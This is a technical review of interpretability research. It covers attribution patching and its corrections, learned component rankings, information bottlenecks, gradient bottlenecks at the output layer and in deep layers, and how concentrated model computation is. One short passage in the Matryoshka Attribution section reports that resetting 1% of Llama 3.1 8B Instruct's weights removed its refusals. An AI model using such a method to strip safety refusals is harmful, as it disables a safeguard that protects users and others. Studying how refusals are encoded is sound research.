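This can be an improvement because GELU has a dip. At an input of −0.75, its slope is almost exactly zero and its value is −0.17. If a patch moves the input from −0.75 to 1, the output rises by 1.01, to 0.84. The gradient predicts a rise of about 0.001, which makes the neuron look irrelevant. RelP predicts 1.75 × 0.227 = 0.40, which is closer but still less than half the true change.

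Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with activation patching on 100 prompts of the "Mary and John" type. These are some of the correlations:

| Model and component | Attribution patching | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, MLP blocks | 0.006 | 0.956 |
| GPT-2 Large, attention | 0.461 | 0.965 |
| GPT-2 Small, MLP blocks | 0.195 | 0.992 |
| GPT-2 Small, attention | 0.979 | 0.962 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MLP blocks | 0.910 | 0.952 |
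| Qwen2 7B, MLP blocks | 0.471 | 0.622 |
| Qwen2 7B, attention | 0.395 | 0.569 |

The jump from 0.006 to 0.956 is the largest in the comparison. For attention, attribution patching's estimates were already close to the true effects in most of the smaller models, and RelP did slightly worse than attribution patching in GPT-2 Small. Neither method was reliable on Qwen2 7B, the largest model. RelP also needs suitable rules for each architecture, and the researchers applied none for attention, so the gradient of a saturated softmax was as misleading as before.

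### Correcting the estimate

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, keep the gradient and add the next term of the Taylor series, which accounts for how the gradient itself changes:

$$\hat{I}_{2}(n) = \nabla M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the change in the activation and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the score. The full matrix is far too large to compute, but the formula uses only its product with $\delta$, which takes one extra backward pass. For the sigmoid whose input moves from 5 to 0, the new term is −0.08 and the corrected estimate is −0.12. This is closer to the true value of −0.493 than the uncorrected −0.03, but still far off. Splitting the move into five equal steps and applying the formula at each gives −0.489.

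If the second term is large relative to the first, the estimate may be unreliable. In the sigmoid example, the ratio of their sizes, called the reliability score, is about 2.5, so the correction is larger than the estimate. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. It also flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those were that far off. This may be good enough for a filter before further checks. On GPT-2 Small, correcting only the flagged heads gave 97% of the benefit for 28% of the computation.

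They measured the error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, "Mary and John" | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, "Mary and John" | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Pythia-410M, "Mary and John" | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |

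In Pythia-410M, the patches were so large that a single step overshot and more than doubled the error. The correction helped little with factual recall on any model, although the errors there were the largest to begin with. Integrated gradients, an older method that averages the gradient at several points between the two activations, did no better on these tasks in the smaller models. Zhang and Wang did not run it on the larger models because it would have taken about 25 days of GPU time per task.

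They conclude that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to a patch, not from the curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function. Corrections that used only the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction. They fault AtP\* for relying on such local information, but left it out of their comparison because it works at a different level of detail. The criticism also seems too broad, since the softmax that AtP\* recomputes is downstream of a patched key.

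*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tested attribution patching on π0.5, a model that controls robots, and found no significant correlation with activation patching (0.089). For directional changes, the estimated effect was the largest positive one of all the types of change tested, but the measured effect was negative. For the other changes, the estimates were reasonable in early layers and increasingly too small in later ones. This pattern doesn't fit easily with Zhang and Wang's explanation, because a late layer has less network after it to distort the estimate.

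A few exact measurements can also correct the estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that in GPT-2 four components accounted for 80% of the error, errors on one prompt tended to have the same sign, and each component's error recurred across prompts. On a single prompt, they therefore patch a small sample of components, take the median error and add it to the estimates for all the unpatched components. If the sampled errors are −0.02, −0.03 and −0.10, an estimate of 0.05 for an unpatched component becomes 0.02. They use their remaining patching runs on the components with the largest estimates.

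On neurons in Gemma 2 9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26%, compared with spending the same computing time only on the largest estimates. The error fell further for a component's average effect over many prompts. Zhang and colleagues learned each head's typical error from a few fully measured prompts, then used it to reduce the error of these averages by 75% to 79% on factual completion, the kind of task where the second-order correction had helped least. They project that within a few thousand prompts, the method saves as much computing time as the initial measurements take. Someone investigating a single wrong answer can get only the smaller reduction in error.

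### Learning which components to keep

All the methods so far estimate the effect of changing one component while the others stay as they are. The sum of these effects can differ greatly from the effect of changing many components together, for instance when one component compensates for another. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a score for each component, so that the highest-scoring components preserve the model's behaviour when all the others are changed.

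Each training step draws a random budget $k$, the number of components to keep. Adding the same constant to every component's score and applying a sigmoid turns the scores into weights between 0 and 1, with the constant chosen so that the weights add up to $k$. With scores of 2, 0 and −2, a budget of one gives weights of about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04, and a budget of two gives 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Each component then outputs a mixture of its normal activation and its activation on a contrasting prompt, with the weight setting the proportions. If the model's answer gets worse, gradient descent adjusts the scores. Because a larger budget raises every weight, each smaller set of components is contained in the larger ones, and a single training run produces a ranking for every size.

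After one training step, the scores are on average equivalent to a centred form of integrated gradients. The approach therefore amounts to a gradient method that keeps testing its ranking against the model's behaviour. The scores give an order of priority but have no unit such as logits.

The method came first on the official leaderboard of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark with 5.6 points, against 1.95 for the runner-up. This entry ranked the connections between components, not the components themselves. The benchmark keeps the top-ranked fraction of the model, patches the rest with activations from a contrasting prompt, and measures the logit difference between the right answer and the alternative. This difference is scaled so that 0 corresponds to patching everything and 1 to the intact model. The final score is the average of the scaled values over fractions from 0.1% to 100%.

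An average of 5.6 therefore means that the trimmed models favoured the right answer by a much wider margin than the intact model did, so they did not faithfully reproduce the original computation. Arora and colleagues point out that the measure has no upper limit, so high values at some sizes can hide failures at others. Results from keeping large fractions of the model also dominate the average, and even a random ranking gets about 0.25 points from the range between keeping half the model and keeping all of it. Arora and colleagues propose a second measure, which counts how often the trimmed model still prefers the right answer and gives more weight to small sets.

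They also applied the method to weights. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones, and they looked for the weight changes behind the refusals. Resetting 1% of the weights to their values before this training removed the refusals while the model kept its other abilities.

### Measuring with noise

Inserted information bottlenecks give their results in bits, not in changes of the score. The original method in *Restricting the Flow*, designed for image classifiers, blends each number $R$ in a layer's activations with random noise $\epsilon$ that has the same mean and variance:

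$$Z = \lambda R + (1 - \lambda)\,\epsilon$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the number passes unchanged, and at $\lambda = 0$ only noise gets through. An optimiser then adjusts every $\lambda$ for one particular input to minimise

$$\text{task loss} + \beta \times \text{information let through}$$

The first term helps preserve the answer, and the second encourages more noise. A larger $\beta$ tightens the bottleneck. The model's weights don't change.

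The amount of information depends on how well one can tell the blended value apart from pure noise. If $R$ lies $r$ standard deviations from its mean and follows a normal distribution, the count is

$$\text{bits} = \frac{(1-\lambda)^2 + \lambda^2 r^2 - 1 - 2\ln(1-\lambda)}{2\ln 2}$$

For a number one standard deviation from its mean, this gives 0 bits at $\lambda = 0$, 0.64 at $\lambda = 0.5$ and 3.19 at $\lambda = 0.9$. Adding up the bits at each position shows where the optimiser had to let information through.

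The total is an upper limit, because the method treats all the numbers as independent and counts information twice when two of them share it. If the count for a part is zero, the model can give its answer without that part, but it may still use it in normal operation, when there is no noise. A high count is even less conclusive, because when two words carry the same fact, the optimiser may block one and keep the other.

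*Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers* tested the approach on BERT, an early transformer, by deleting the 11% of tokens with the highest scores from the unmodified model's input. On film reviews, the probability of the original label fell by 0.229, compared with 0.090 when integrated gradients chose the tokens. On news articles, the bottleneck came last of the three methods tested, with a drop of 0.029 compared with 0.033 and 0.036 for the others. On film reviews, the scores were most useful with the bottleneck after layer 1, 8 or 9, so a count of bits describes only one point in the network.

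Murphy (2026), in *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, objects that such bottlenecks test a finished model under conditions absent from its training. He instead trains a small vision transformer with a separate bottleneck on the output of each of its 36 attention heads. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. Patches in this model can exchange information only through attention, so the bottlenecks measure all the communication between them.

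Without any attention, the model classified 69.2% of test images correctly, and an unrestricted model reached 78.2%. About one nat (1.44 bits) of information per ten patches raised accuracy by one to two percentage points over the model without attention. Only one head remained active under the tightest limit, and looser limits left 4, 14 and finally all 36 heads active.

The one surviving head seemed to mark patches as part of a repeated pattern. To test this, Murphy copied a patch to 4, 16 or 64 other places in the same image, and the head's output shifted further with each increase. A head that appeared to respond to repetition also emerged in all three models he trained with this limit from different random starting points. *Transformers as Communication Systems* extends this kind of restricted training to models that learn from images without labels.

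In the most restricted model, the remaining head is a bottleneck by the strictest standard, since information can't pass between patches any other way. But the training created that bottleneck, and an ordinary model of the same size may spread the same information over many heads. Murphy also needed a separate training run of 1,000 passes through the data for each limit, which would take too much compute for a large language model.

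## How do error signals travel backward in training, and where are they cut down?

Components acquire their roles during training, as the error signal passes back through them from the loss. Researchers have argued that too little of this signal gets through at the matrix that produces the logits and at the deepest layers.

### From the loss to the components

The signal begins with one number for each token in the vocabulary. If $p_k$ is the probability that the model gave token $k$, the gradient of the loss with respect to that token's logit is

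$$g_k = \begin{cases} p_k - 1 & \text{for the correct token} \\ p_k & \text{for every other token} \end{cases}$$

If a model assigns a probability of 0.25 to each of the four tokens in its vocabulary and the first token is correct, the gradient with respect to the logits is (−0.75, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). Training moves against the gradient, so it pushes the first logit up and the other three down.

The model computed the logits by multiplying the final vector $h$ by the output matrix $U$, and the signal returns through the same matrix, as $U^\top g$. $U$ has one row per token, so $U^\top g$ is a sum of these rows, each weighted by the token's entry in $g$. With a residual stream only two numbers wide, the matrix might be

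$$U = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The returned signal is then −0.75 × (1, 0) + 0.25 × (−1, 0) + 0.25 × (0, 1) + 0.25 × (0, −1) = (−1, 0). The terms for the third and fourth tokens cancel, and training pushes $h$ in the direction (1, 0), towards the first token and away from the second.

Next the signal travels down the residual stream. In most current language models, each component normalises its own input, an arrangement called pre-norm. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of a component's output with respect to its input, the signal below the component is

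$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_\ell} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{\ell+1}} + J^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{\ell+1}}$$

At a residual connection, the error signal sent backward is the sum of two terms. One bypasses the component and arrives unchanged, and the other is the component's own contribution. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (2026) cautions that the unchanged term doesn't guarantee a minimum signal. If (2, 0) arrives from later layers and the component adds (−1.9, 0), the two nearly cancel and only (0.1, 0) continues backward.

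Within an attention head, the signal reaches each source position in proportion to its attention weight. A position with a weight near zero therefore receives almost no correction, even if it held the word the model should have used. In an MLP block, a neuron blocks the signal when it is on a flat part of its activation function. Normalisation can also weaken the signal, because dividing a large vector by its size makes the result insensitive to small changes in that vector. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) reports that normalisation compressed most the gradients that attention had amplified most, which kept them from growing out of control.

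### Reading a gradient as words

For a prompt of $n$ tokens, *Backward Lens* writes the gradient of a weight matrix as a sum of products, each pairing one token's layer input $x_i$ with its error factor $\delta_i$:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i^\top \delta_i$$

Every row of a single product is a multiple of the same vector, $\delta_i$, so the product has rank one and the sum has rank at most $n$. An MLP matrix in GPT-2 XL has 1,600 × 6,400 entries, about 10 million, but its gradient for a ten-token prompt is built from ten pairs of vectors. On 100 prompts in GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B, the rank equalled the number of tokens more than 98.5% of the time in every layer except the last. In the last layer the rank was one, because the loss covered only the final prediction and nothing above the last MLP block moves signals between positions. In ordinary pretraining, a batch holds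 far more tokens than the matrix has rows, so the number of tokens no longer limits the rank.

Some of these vectors are as wide as the residual stream, so multiplying them by the output matrix shows which tokens they favour. This technique, the logit lens, is more commonly used on vectors from the forward pass. The error signal starts as a sum of token vectors in which the correct token has a negative weight, so that token should rank lowest. When the researchers edited GPT-2 Small to complete "Obama grew up in" with "Paris", the lowest-ranked token in most layers was "Paris" or something related, such as "Macron".

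A training update adds or subtracts copies of the inputs $x_i$ in the first matrix of an MLP block, which makes neurons respond more or less strongly to similar inputs. It also subtracts the error vectors $\delta_i$ in the second matrix, which shifts the block's output towards the target token, "Paris". In GPT-2 XL, the largest error vectors occurred at the subject's tokens in early layers and at the last token around the second quarter of the layers. Most other tokens had error vectors close to zero.

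The researchers then tried to edit facts without a backward pass. They multiplied the last token's input to one MLP matrix by the vector of the desired answer, and added the result to the matrix. On 1,000 facts, this did about as well as established editing methods on the edited prompt, but it carried over to paraphrases less well than ROME, one of those methods. This is fairly good evidence that the answer's token vector makes up much of the signal. However, the study covers only single edits with plain gradient descent, and the readings were hard to interpret in early layers.

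### The output matrix as a gradient bottleneck

Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, claim that the output matrix destroys most of the error signal before it reaches the rest of the model. With a residual stream $D$ numbers wide and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the gradient of the logits has $V$ entries, but $U^\top g$ has only $D$. The part of $g$ that survives is the part that one can build from the columns of $U$. In the four-token example, the columns are (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1), and the gradient splits like this:

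$$(-0.75,\ 0.25,\ 0.25,\ 0.25) = \underbrace{(-0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0,\ 0)}_{\text{returns}} + \underbrace{(-0.25,\ -0.25,\ 0.25,\ 0.25)}_{\text{lost}}$$

These vectors have lengths 0.87, 0.71 and 0.50, so about 82% of the length returns and about 58% is lost. The percentages sum to more than 100% because the squares of the lengths add up, not the lengths. The lost part would raise the first two logits and lower the last two, which no choice of $h$ can do because this matrix always gives the first two tokens opposite logits. The returned part also distorts the correction, since the second token's entry doubles from 0.25 to 0.5 and the third and fourth tokens' entries become zero.

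In GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 models, Godey and Artzi found that the lost part of the gradient is 95% to 99% as long as the full gradient. By the same rule of squares, the surviving part is 14% to 31% as long. This fits the cosine similarities they report between the full gradient and its surviving part, which are mostly 0.1 to 0.3. A random choice of 4,096 directions in a vocabulary of 128,000 would preserve about 18% of the length, so real output matrices seem to preserve the gradient little better than chance. A matrix built for the purpose could do much better, since fewer than 1,000 directions could express 70% of the gradient in a Pythia model. In Llama 3.1 70B, the correct token's entry kept its sign, but the next five to ten entries shrank and more of the remaining length went to noise among unlikely tokens.

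They also prove that one training step on a batch can change the logits in at most $2D$ independent directions, $D$ by changing the output matrix and $D$ by changing the final vectors. Across many contexts, the logit gradient can vary in almost $V$ such directions. The comparison is with a model that could adjust every logit in every context freely. Such a model would be a lookup table, so falling short of it isn't obviously a defect.

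To measure the effect on learning, Godey and Artzi trained eight models with the same six-layer transformer and about 2 billion parameters each. They replaced the output matrix with a product of two smaller ones, which limited its rank to between 32 and 4,096. The rank-4,096 model needed 700 million tokens to reach the loss that the rank-32 model had after 11 billion. Weighted benchmark averages were 41.4 at rank 32, 47.2 at rank 256 and 49.4 at rank 4,096, so most of the gain came by rank 256.

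A second experiment used an artificial language, SpamLang, in which every sequence repeats a single randomly chosen symbol. A transformer with a stream 576 numbers wide was trained on 41 million tokens of this language. With small vocabularies it learned the pattern at most learning rates, but with 131,072 symbols it failed at every rate tested. The paper proves that a width of two is enough to represent the solution, and concludes that the obstacle must lie in the training signal.

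### Testing the returned signal alone

Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, agrees that part of the logit gradient is lost at the output layer but disputes that this is harmful. The final vector has only $D$ numbers, so its exact gradient also has $D$. The lost part describes changes to the logits that no small change in that vector could make. A low-rank output matrix also limits which predictions the model can produce, so the 2-billion-parameter experiment can't separate the effect of a poorer training signal from the effect of this limit.

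Murugan separated the two by leaving the predictions and the output matrix's own updates intact and reducing only the rank of the signal that returns to the transformer. A second set of models had a low-rank output matrix like Godey and Artzi's. These are the average increases in loss over five runs:

| Width of the stream | Rank | Only the returned signal reduced | Output matrix reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
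| 32 | 16 | 0.063 | 0.144 |
| 32 | 8 | 0.080 | 0.183 |
| 32 | 4 | 0.202 | 0.293 |
| 96 | 48 | 0.059 | 0.180 |

Cutting the returned signal did harm, but the low-rank matrix did considerably more harm. In the wider model, the effect of cutting the signal is uncertain, because the effect's 95% interval extends slightly below zero when the run that Murugan used to choose the learning rates is excluded.

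The lost part of the error signal $g$ doesn't travel back, but it still trains the output matrix $U$, whose gradient is $g h^\top$. Suppose $h$ is (0.1, 0) in the four-token example, which leaves $g$ almost unchanged. With a learning rate of 1, the lost part then adds (0.025, 0.025, −0.025, −0.025) to the first column of $U$. That column now has nonzero entries for the third and fourth tokens, so a later signal can return along a slightly different direction. When Murugan removed the lost part from the output matrix's updates in the narrower model, the loss rose by 0.625, more than in any case in the table.

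Murugan also found a flaw in SpamLang. Each 64-token sequence contains only one random draw, so the model saw about five independent sequences per symbol with 131,072 symbols, compared with more than 600 with 1,024 symbols. In a control with a fixed mapping from symbols to answers, 64 repetitions taught the model no more than one did. With 128 training positions per symbol, accuracy was perfect when they came from 128 separate draws but 26.6% when they came from two. The control used a simpler model without attention and deliberately ruled out copying, which a transformer could learn as a general rule. Too few independent draws are therefore a plausible but unproven explanation for the failure on SpamLang.

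Another control added output tokens that were never correct, and raising their number from 256 to 4,096 did no harm. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model soon gives such tokens almost no probability, so they contribute almost nothing to the gradient.

If the missing signal were valuable, delivering it by another route should help. Murugan tried random and adaptive return matrices, extra routes into several layers, additional losses at intermediate layers, and a route optimised on fresh data. None reliably beat ordinary backpropagation with a well-chosen learning rate. Godey and Artzi had also tried to fix the problem, but their attempts slowed training.

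The experiments with low-rank matrices show that a narrow output layer hurts training at a realistic scale, but they don't show why. Murugan's main test isolates the returned signal but can only remove directions from it, so it can't show whether adding the missing ones would help. The auxiliary routes test this directly, but only for the designs Murugan tried. Murugan's single-author study, developed with OpenAI's coding agent Codex, also used models of at most 2.26 million parameters, roughly a thousandth the size of Godey and Artzi's. The output matrix counts as a bottleneck for learning, since narrowing what returns through it makes the model learn less well, but nobody has yet shown that its normal width holds back a large model.

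### Do deep layers receive or contribute too little?

The dispute over depth began with the observation that removing many deep layers does little harm to a model's performance. In *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) deleted layers one at a time from Qwen3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek models. For most of the deeper layers, the deletion hardly affected scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. In Qwen3 8B, nearly half the layers each turned the running vector by less than 36 degrees.

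Sun and colleagues blame pre-norm for making the deep layers expendable. Pre-norm normalises each component's input, but the stream to which the component adds its output keeps growing. If every layer adds a vector of size 1 at right angles to the others, the stream has size 2 after four layers and size 10 after a hundred. The fifth layer's output is then half the size of the stream, and the 101st layer's is a tenth. To test this explanation, they trained two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in normalisation. With post-norm, which normalises the stream after each addition, the early layers became expendable instead of the deep ones.

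Sun and colleagues also found that the derivatives of deep layers approach the identity matrix, and they argue that such layers barely contribute to training. But an identity matrix passes an error signal on unchanged, so these layers don't block it. The weights of a layer near the top can still get a smaller gradient than those of lower layers, because the signal picks up contributions from other components on its way down. *Mix-LN* (2024) and *Multi-Gate Residuals* (2026) report weaker gradients in the deep layers of pre-norm models.

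In *Closing the Loop* (2026), which studies models that run the same 24 layers repeatedly, the gradient fell only about eightfold from the first layer to the last with pre-norm. With post-norm, the first 23 layers received gradients 5 to 16 orders of magnitude smaller than the last layer's, so nearly all the learning took place in the last layer. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients, so an eightfold difference in gradients needn't produce an eightfold difference in learning.

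How much deep layers seem to contribute depends on the test. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped single layers of Llama 3.1 70B on maths problems. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on the computations of later layers and barely any on later tokens, but these layers mattered as much as the earlier ones for the token the model was about to predict. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half mainly refines the current prediction. Measuring only how layers build on each other would miss this contribution.

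Extra layers can also help even when many of them look weak. Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, trained models of different depths and replaced each layer in turn with its best linear approximation. They counted a layer as effective if replacing it raised the loss by more than 10%. All 12 layers of the shallowest model were effective, compared with 18 of 32 in the deepest. The deepest model still predicted text slightly better, with a perplexity of 13.47 compared with 13.72 (lower is better), but it had 2.6 times as many parameters. The test is also strict, because a layer whose useful work is all linear fails it.

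*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) offers a different explanation, in which many similar layers act like an ensemble whose errors average out. Removing any one layer would then barely raise the loss, although together the layers lower it. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, found that the share of effective layers stayed about the same in Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and didn't rise for harder problems. Both the dilution and ensemble explanations could fit this result.

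The proposed remedies don't establish the cause either. Sun and colleagues multiply each normalised input by $1/\sqrt{\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the layer's number, which slows the growth of the stream. Their models reached a lower loss at every size from 130 million to 7 billion parameters, but the scaling doesn't obviously make deep layers contribute more. In the right-angle example, if outputs scale with inputs, the 101st layer's output falls from 10% to about 4% of the stream's size, so any benefit must come from what the layers then learn. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found no improvement in the use of depth from this scaling on three diagnostics, whereas models that gained layers during training did use their depth more.

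Architecture clearly matters at extreme depths. In *LayerRoPE* (2026), ordinary pre-norm models stopped improving after 256 layers and got worse at 512, while models with Sun and colleagues' scaling already did worse beyond 96. In *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, Chen and Wei (2026) changed the skip connection in post-norm to stop the gradient from vanishing, and their models beat pre-norm at every depth from 64 to 1,024 layers. Both papers promote their own designs, and most of these depths far exceed the 80 layers of Llama 3.1 70B. A lower loss also doesn't show that the deepest layers contribute more.

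## How is concentration measured, and how concentrated are real models?

A concentration measure condenses a model's list of attribution scores into one number. Researchers use several such measures, and one list can be more concentrated than another by one measure but less concentrated by a different one.

### Shares, entropy and effective number

Most measures start from shares. Suppose for now that no attribution is negative. The share of component $i$ is then its attribution $a_i$ divided by the total:

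$$p_i = \frac{a_i}{\sum_j a_j}$$

The top share is the largest of these. Entropy takes all of them into account:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

It is 0 bits if one component holds everything, and it rises as the shares become more even. The effective number is easier to picture:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

Five equal shares give an effective number of 5, and a single share of 100% gives 1. Researchers also count how many of the largest components it takes to reach some fraction of the total, such as 80%.

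| Measure | Shares of 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.05, 0.05 | Five shares of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Top share | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Entropy | 1.46 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Effective number | 1.9 | 5 |
| Components for 80% | 2 | 4 |

Here all four measures agree that the first list is more concentrated. If the 0.70 share stays the same but the other 0.30 is spread evenly over 300 components, the effective number is 2.0, which still makes the list far more concentrated than five equal shares. But reaching 80% now takes 101 components, compared with 4 for the equal shares. The measures disagree because the effective number squares each share, so tiny shares barely affect it however many there are, whereas each component needed to reach 80% adds one to the count.

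Researchers can also base the 80% count on damage instead of attribution, by counting the components they have to remove to lower the logit by 80%. In the earlier example with components A to D, A and B together hold 87.5% of the attribution, so two components are enough to reach 80%. But D makes up for the removal of A, so a researcher has to remove three components, for example A, B and D, to lower the logit by 80%.

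### Measures for graphs

Attribution graphs allow measures that also account for how components connect. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (2026), a study of a library of computer-checked mathematics, gives the standard definitions of two such measures, PageRank and betweenness. A node's PageRank is the long-run fraction of time a walker spends there if it follows a random outgoing edge 85% of the time and otherwise jumps to a random node. A node's betweenness is the number of shortest paths between other nodes that run through it.

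Suppose three input words all feed one feature, which feeds the answer. The feature has a PageRank of 0.34 and lies on all three shortest paths from a word to the answer. If each word has its own feature instead, each feature has a PageRank of 0.13 and lies on one path. Both measures show the difference, but only if we leave out the answer. The answer's PageRank is 0.38 in the first graph and 0.40 in the second, so the maximum over all nodes rises slightly even though the flow is more spread out.

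A node with high betweenness isn't necessarily the only route, because betweenness counts only the shortest paths. Both measures also require non-negative edge weights, so researchers have to drop an attribution graph's negative edges or ignore their signs. These choices matter when researchers compare graphs for right and wrong answers, as *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) does.

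### Positive and negative contributions

Signs cause trouble for shares too. If one component adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 4, the result depends on what one takes as the whole:

| The whole | Size | Share of the +5 component | Components for 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net sum | 1 | 500% | 1 |
| Positive contributions only | 5 | 100% | 1 |
| Absolute values | 9 | 56% | 2 |

In a real model, the choice of total can change the count by a factor of several hundred. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained a model with GPT-2 Small's architecture and divided it into 46,080 components. These were the MLP neurons and the individual numbers in each head's value vector, which Oskin calls channels. For 115 fairly confident predictions, Oskin calculated how much each component contributed directly to the logit of the predicted token. The median number of components needed to reach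 90% of the total was 53 for the net sum, 11,974 for the sum of positive contributions and 23,971 for the sum of absolute values.

Oskin argues that only the net count describes the prediction, and that the contributions which cancel mostly carry information between layers and keep the residual stream organised. But the 53 components account for 90% of the prediction only if the other contributions in favour of the predicted token are assumed to cancel against those opposing it. The opposing contributions were typically 20 times the net sum, so those in favour must have been about 21 times the net sum. The 53 components therefore supply only about 4% of the total contribution in favour of the token.

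Interventions give some evidence that a small number of components can determine a prediction. Oskin removed components in order of contribution, starting with the largest, until the prediction changed, which took a median of 13 removals. In 27% of predictions, removing components in this order never changed the token. Oskin also searched for small sets that could produce the token when every other component at that position was set to zero. The median set had eight components. Eight random components never produced the token, and the eight with the largest contributions produced it only 7% of the time. Ranking components by attribution is therefore a poor way to find the smallest set that can produce the token.

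Those eight components are not a bottleneck either. When Oskin started the search from a random set of components, the search often ended with a different set that also worked. On average, the two sets shared about 31% of their combined components. The model also kept computing normally at the other positions, so it needed far more than eight components to process the whole text.

Oskin applied the same count to twelve models from other developers:

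| Model | For 90% of the net sum | For 90% of absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| OPT 125M | 31 | 3,291 |
| GPT-2 124M | 81 | 21,390 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 132 | 115,729 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 191 | 210,394 |
| Mistral 7B | 330 | 194,783 |

Whether larger models are more concentrated depends on the measure: the number of components or their share of the model. Qwen2.5 7B needs more than twice as many components as GPT-2 to reach 90% of the net sum, but those components make up only 0.03% of the model, compared with 0.18% in GPT-2.

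All these figures cover only direct contributions. When Oskin also traced the contributing components' dependencies back through the layers, the set grew from 53 to 736 components. In the outside models, the traced set made up between 1% and 3.4% of the model.

The count also varies by chance. When Oskin repeated the training with different random starting weights and data orders, the median count in the successful runs ranged from 45 to 107. In the worst failed run, a single component accounted for the model's predictions, so extreme concentration can be a sign that training failed.

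### The choice of unit

How concentrated a prediction looks depends on how finely one divides the model. When Oskin counted each attention head as one component instead of 64 separate channels, the median fell from 53 to 24 components, and attention's share of them rose from 27% to 45%.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found a larger effect in the MLP blocks of Llama 3.1 8B. We can divide a block's work among its neurons, before the last matrix compresses the result, or among the coordinates of the output vector, after the compression. Suppose a single neuron does all the work and adds the same amount to each of the 4,096 coordinates. If every coordinate matters equally for the answer, the effective number is 1 when we count neurons and 4,096 when we count coordinates.

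Arora and colleagues tested this on verb agreement, using sentence openings such as "The secretaries near the cars". They kept the components with the highest attributions, set the others to their average values, and checked how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained. They needed about 100 times as many output coordinates as neurons to reach the same performance. About 200 neurons, counted separately at each token position, were enough to preserve almost all of the preference, and removing them eliminated almost all of it.

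The attribution method also affected the count. With integrated gradients, neurons still seemed less concentrated than the features of a sparse autoencoder, a trained tool that rewrites a vector as a few active features. The difference disappeared with RelP, the modified gradient described earlier, so the earlier impression that neurons were less concentrated came partly from the attribution method. But all the test sentences followed four simple templates, so 200 may be too few for ordinary text.

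Measured concentration also depends on how strict a test the pruned graph must pass. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) divides the weight matrices into small pieces and traces how these produce the word "her" in "The princess lost her crown". A lenient pruning rule leaves six pieces, which give "her" a probability of 0.895 when the others are masked. For "his" in "The prince lost his crown", a stricter rule that also tests robustness to adversarial masking leaves 160 pieces. Since the prompts differ, the rule may not explain the whole gap, but the change of prompt alone seems unlikely to explain a 27-fold difference.

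### Pythia and Qwen2.5

*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) claims that a model's type of attention predicts its concentration better than its size does. The preprint compares two families of open models, Pythia and Qwen2.5. Every head in Pythia has its own keys and values, while several heads in Qwen2.5 share one set. This sharing, called grouped query attention, saves memory when the model generates text. Qwen2.5 1.5B, for example, has 12 heads in each layer but only two sets of keys and values, so six heads share each set.

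Venkatesh ablated heads from most to least important until performance had fallen by 80%. The tasks were "Mary and John" sentences, repeated sequences of random tokens (which require induction heads), and facts such as the capital of France. Venkatesh tested each model both on the facts it knew and on the facts that all three models in its family knew.

| Model | "Mary and John" | Induction | Model's own facts | Facts shared within the family |
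|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 5 | could not do the task | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

The largest gap between models of similar size is on shared facts, where Pythia 1.4B needed 50 ablations and Qwen2.5 1.5B needed one. On induction, Pythia 1.4B needed 22 and Qwen2.5 1.5B needed 6. On the "Mary and John" sentences, Pythia was fairly concentrated too. The largest Pythia model needed 4 ablations on its own facts and 93 on the shared ones, which are easier, so the choice of questions can matter as much as the model family.

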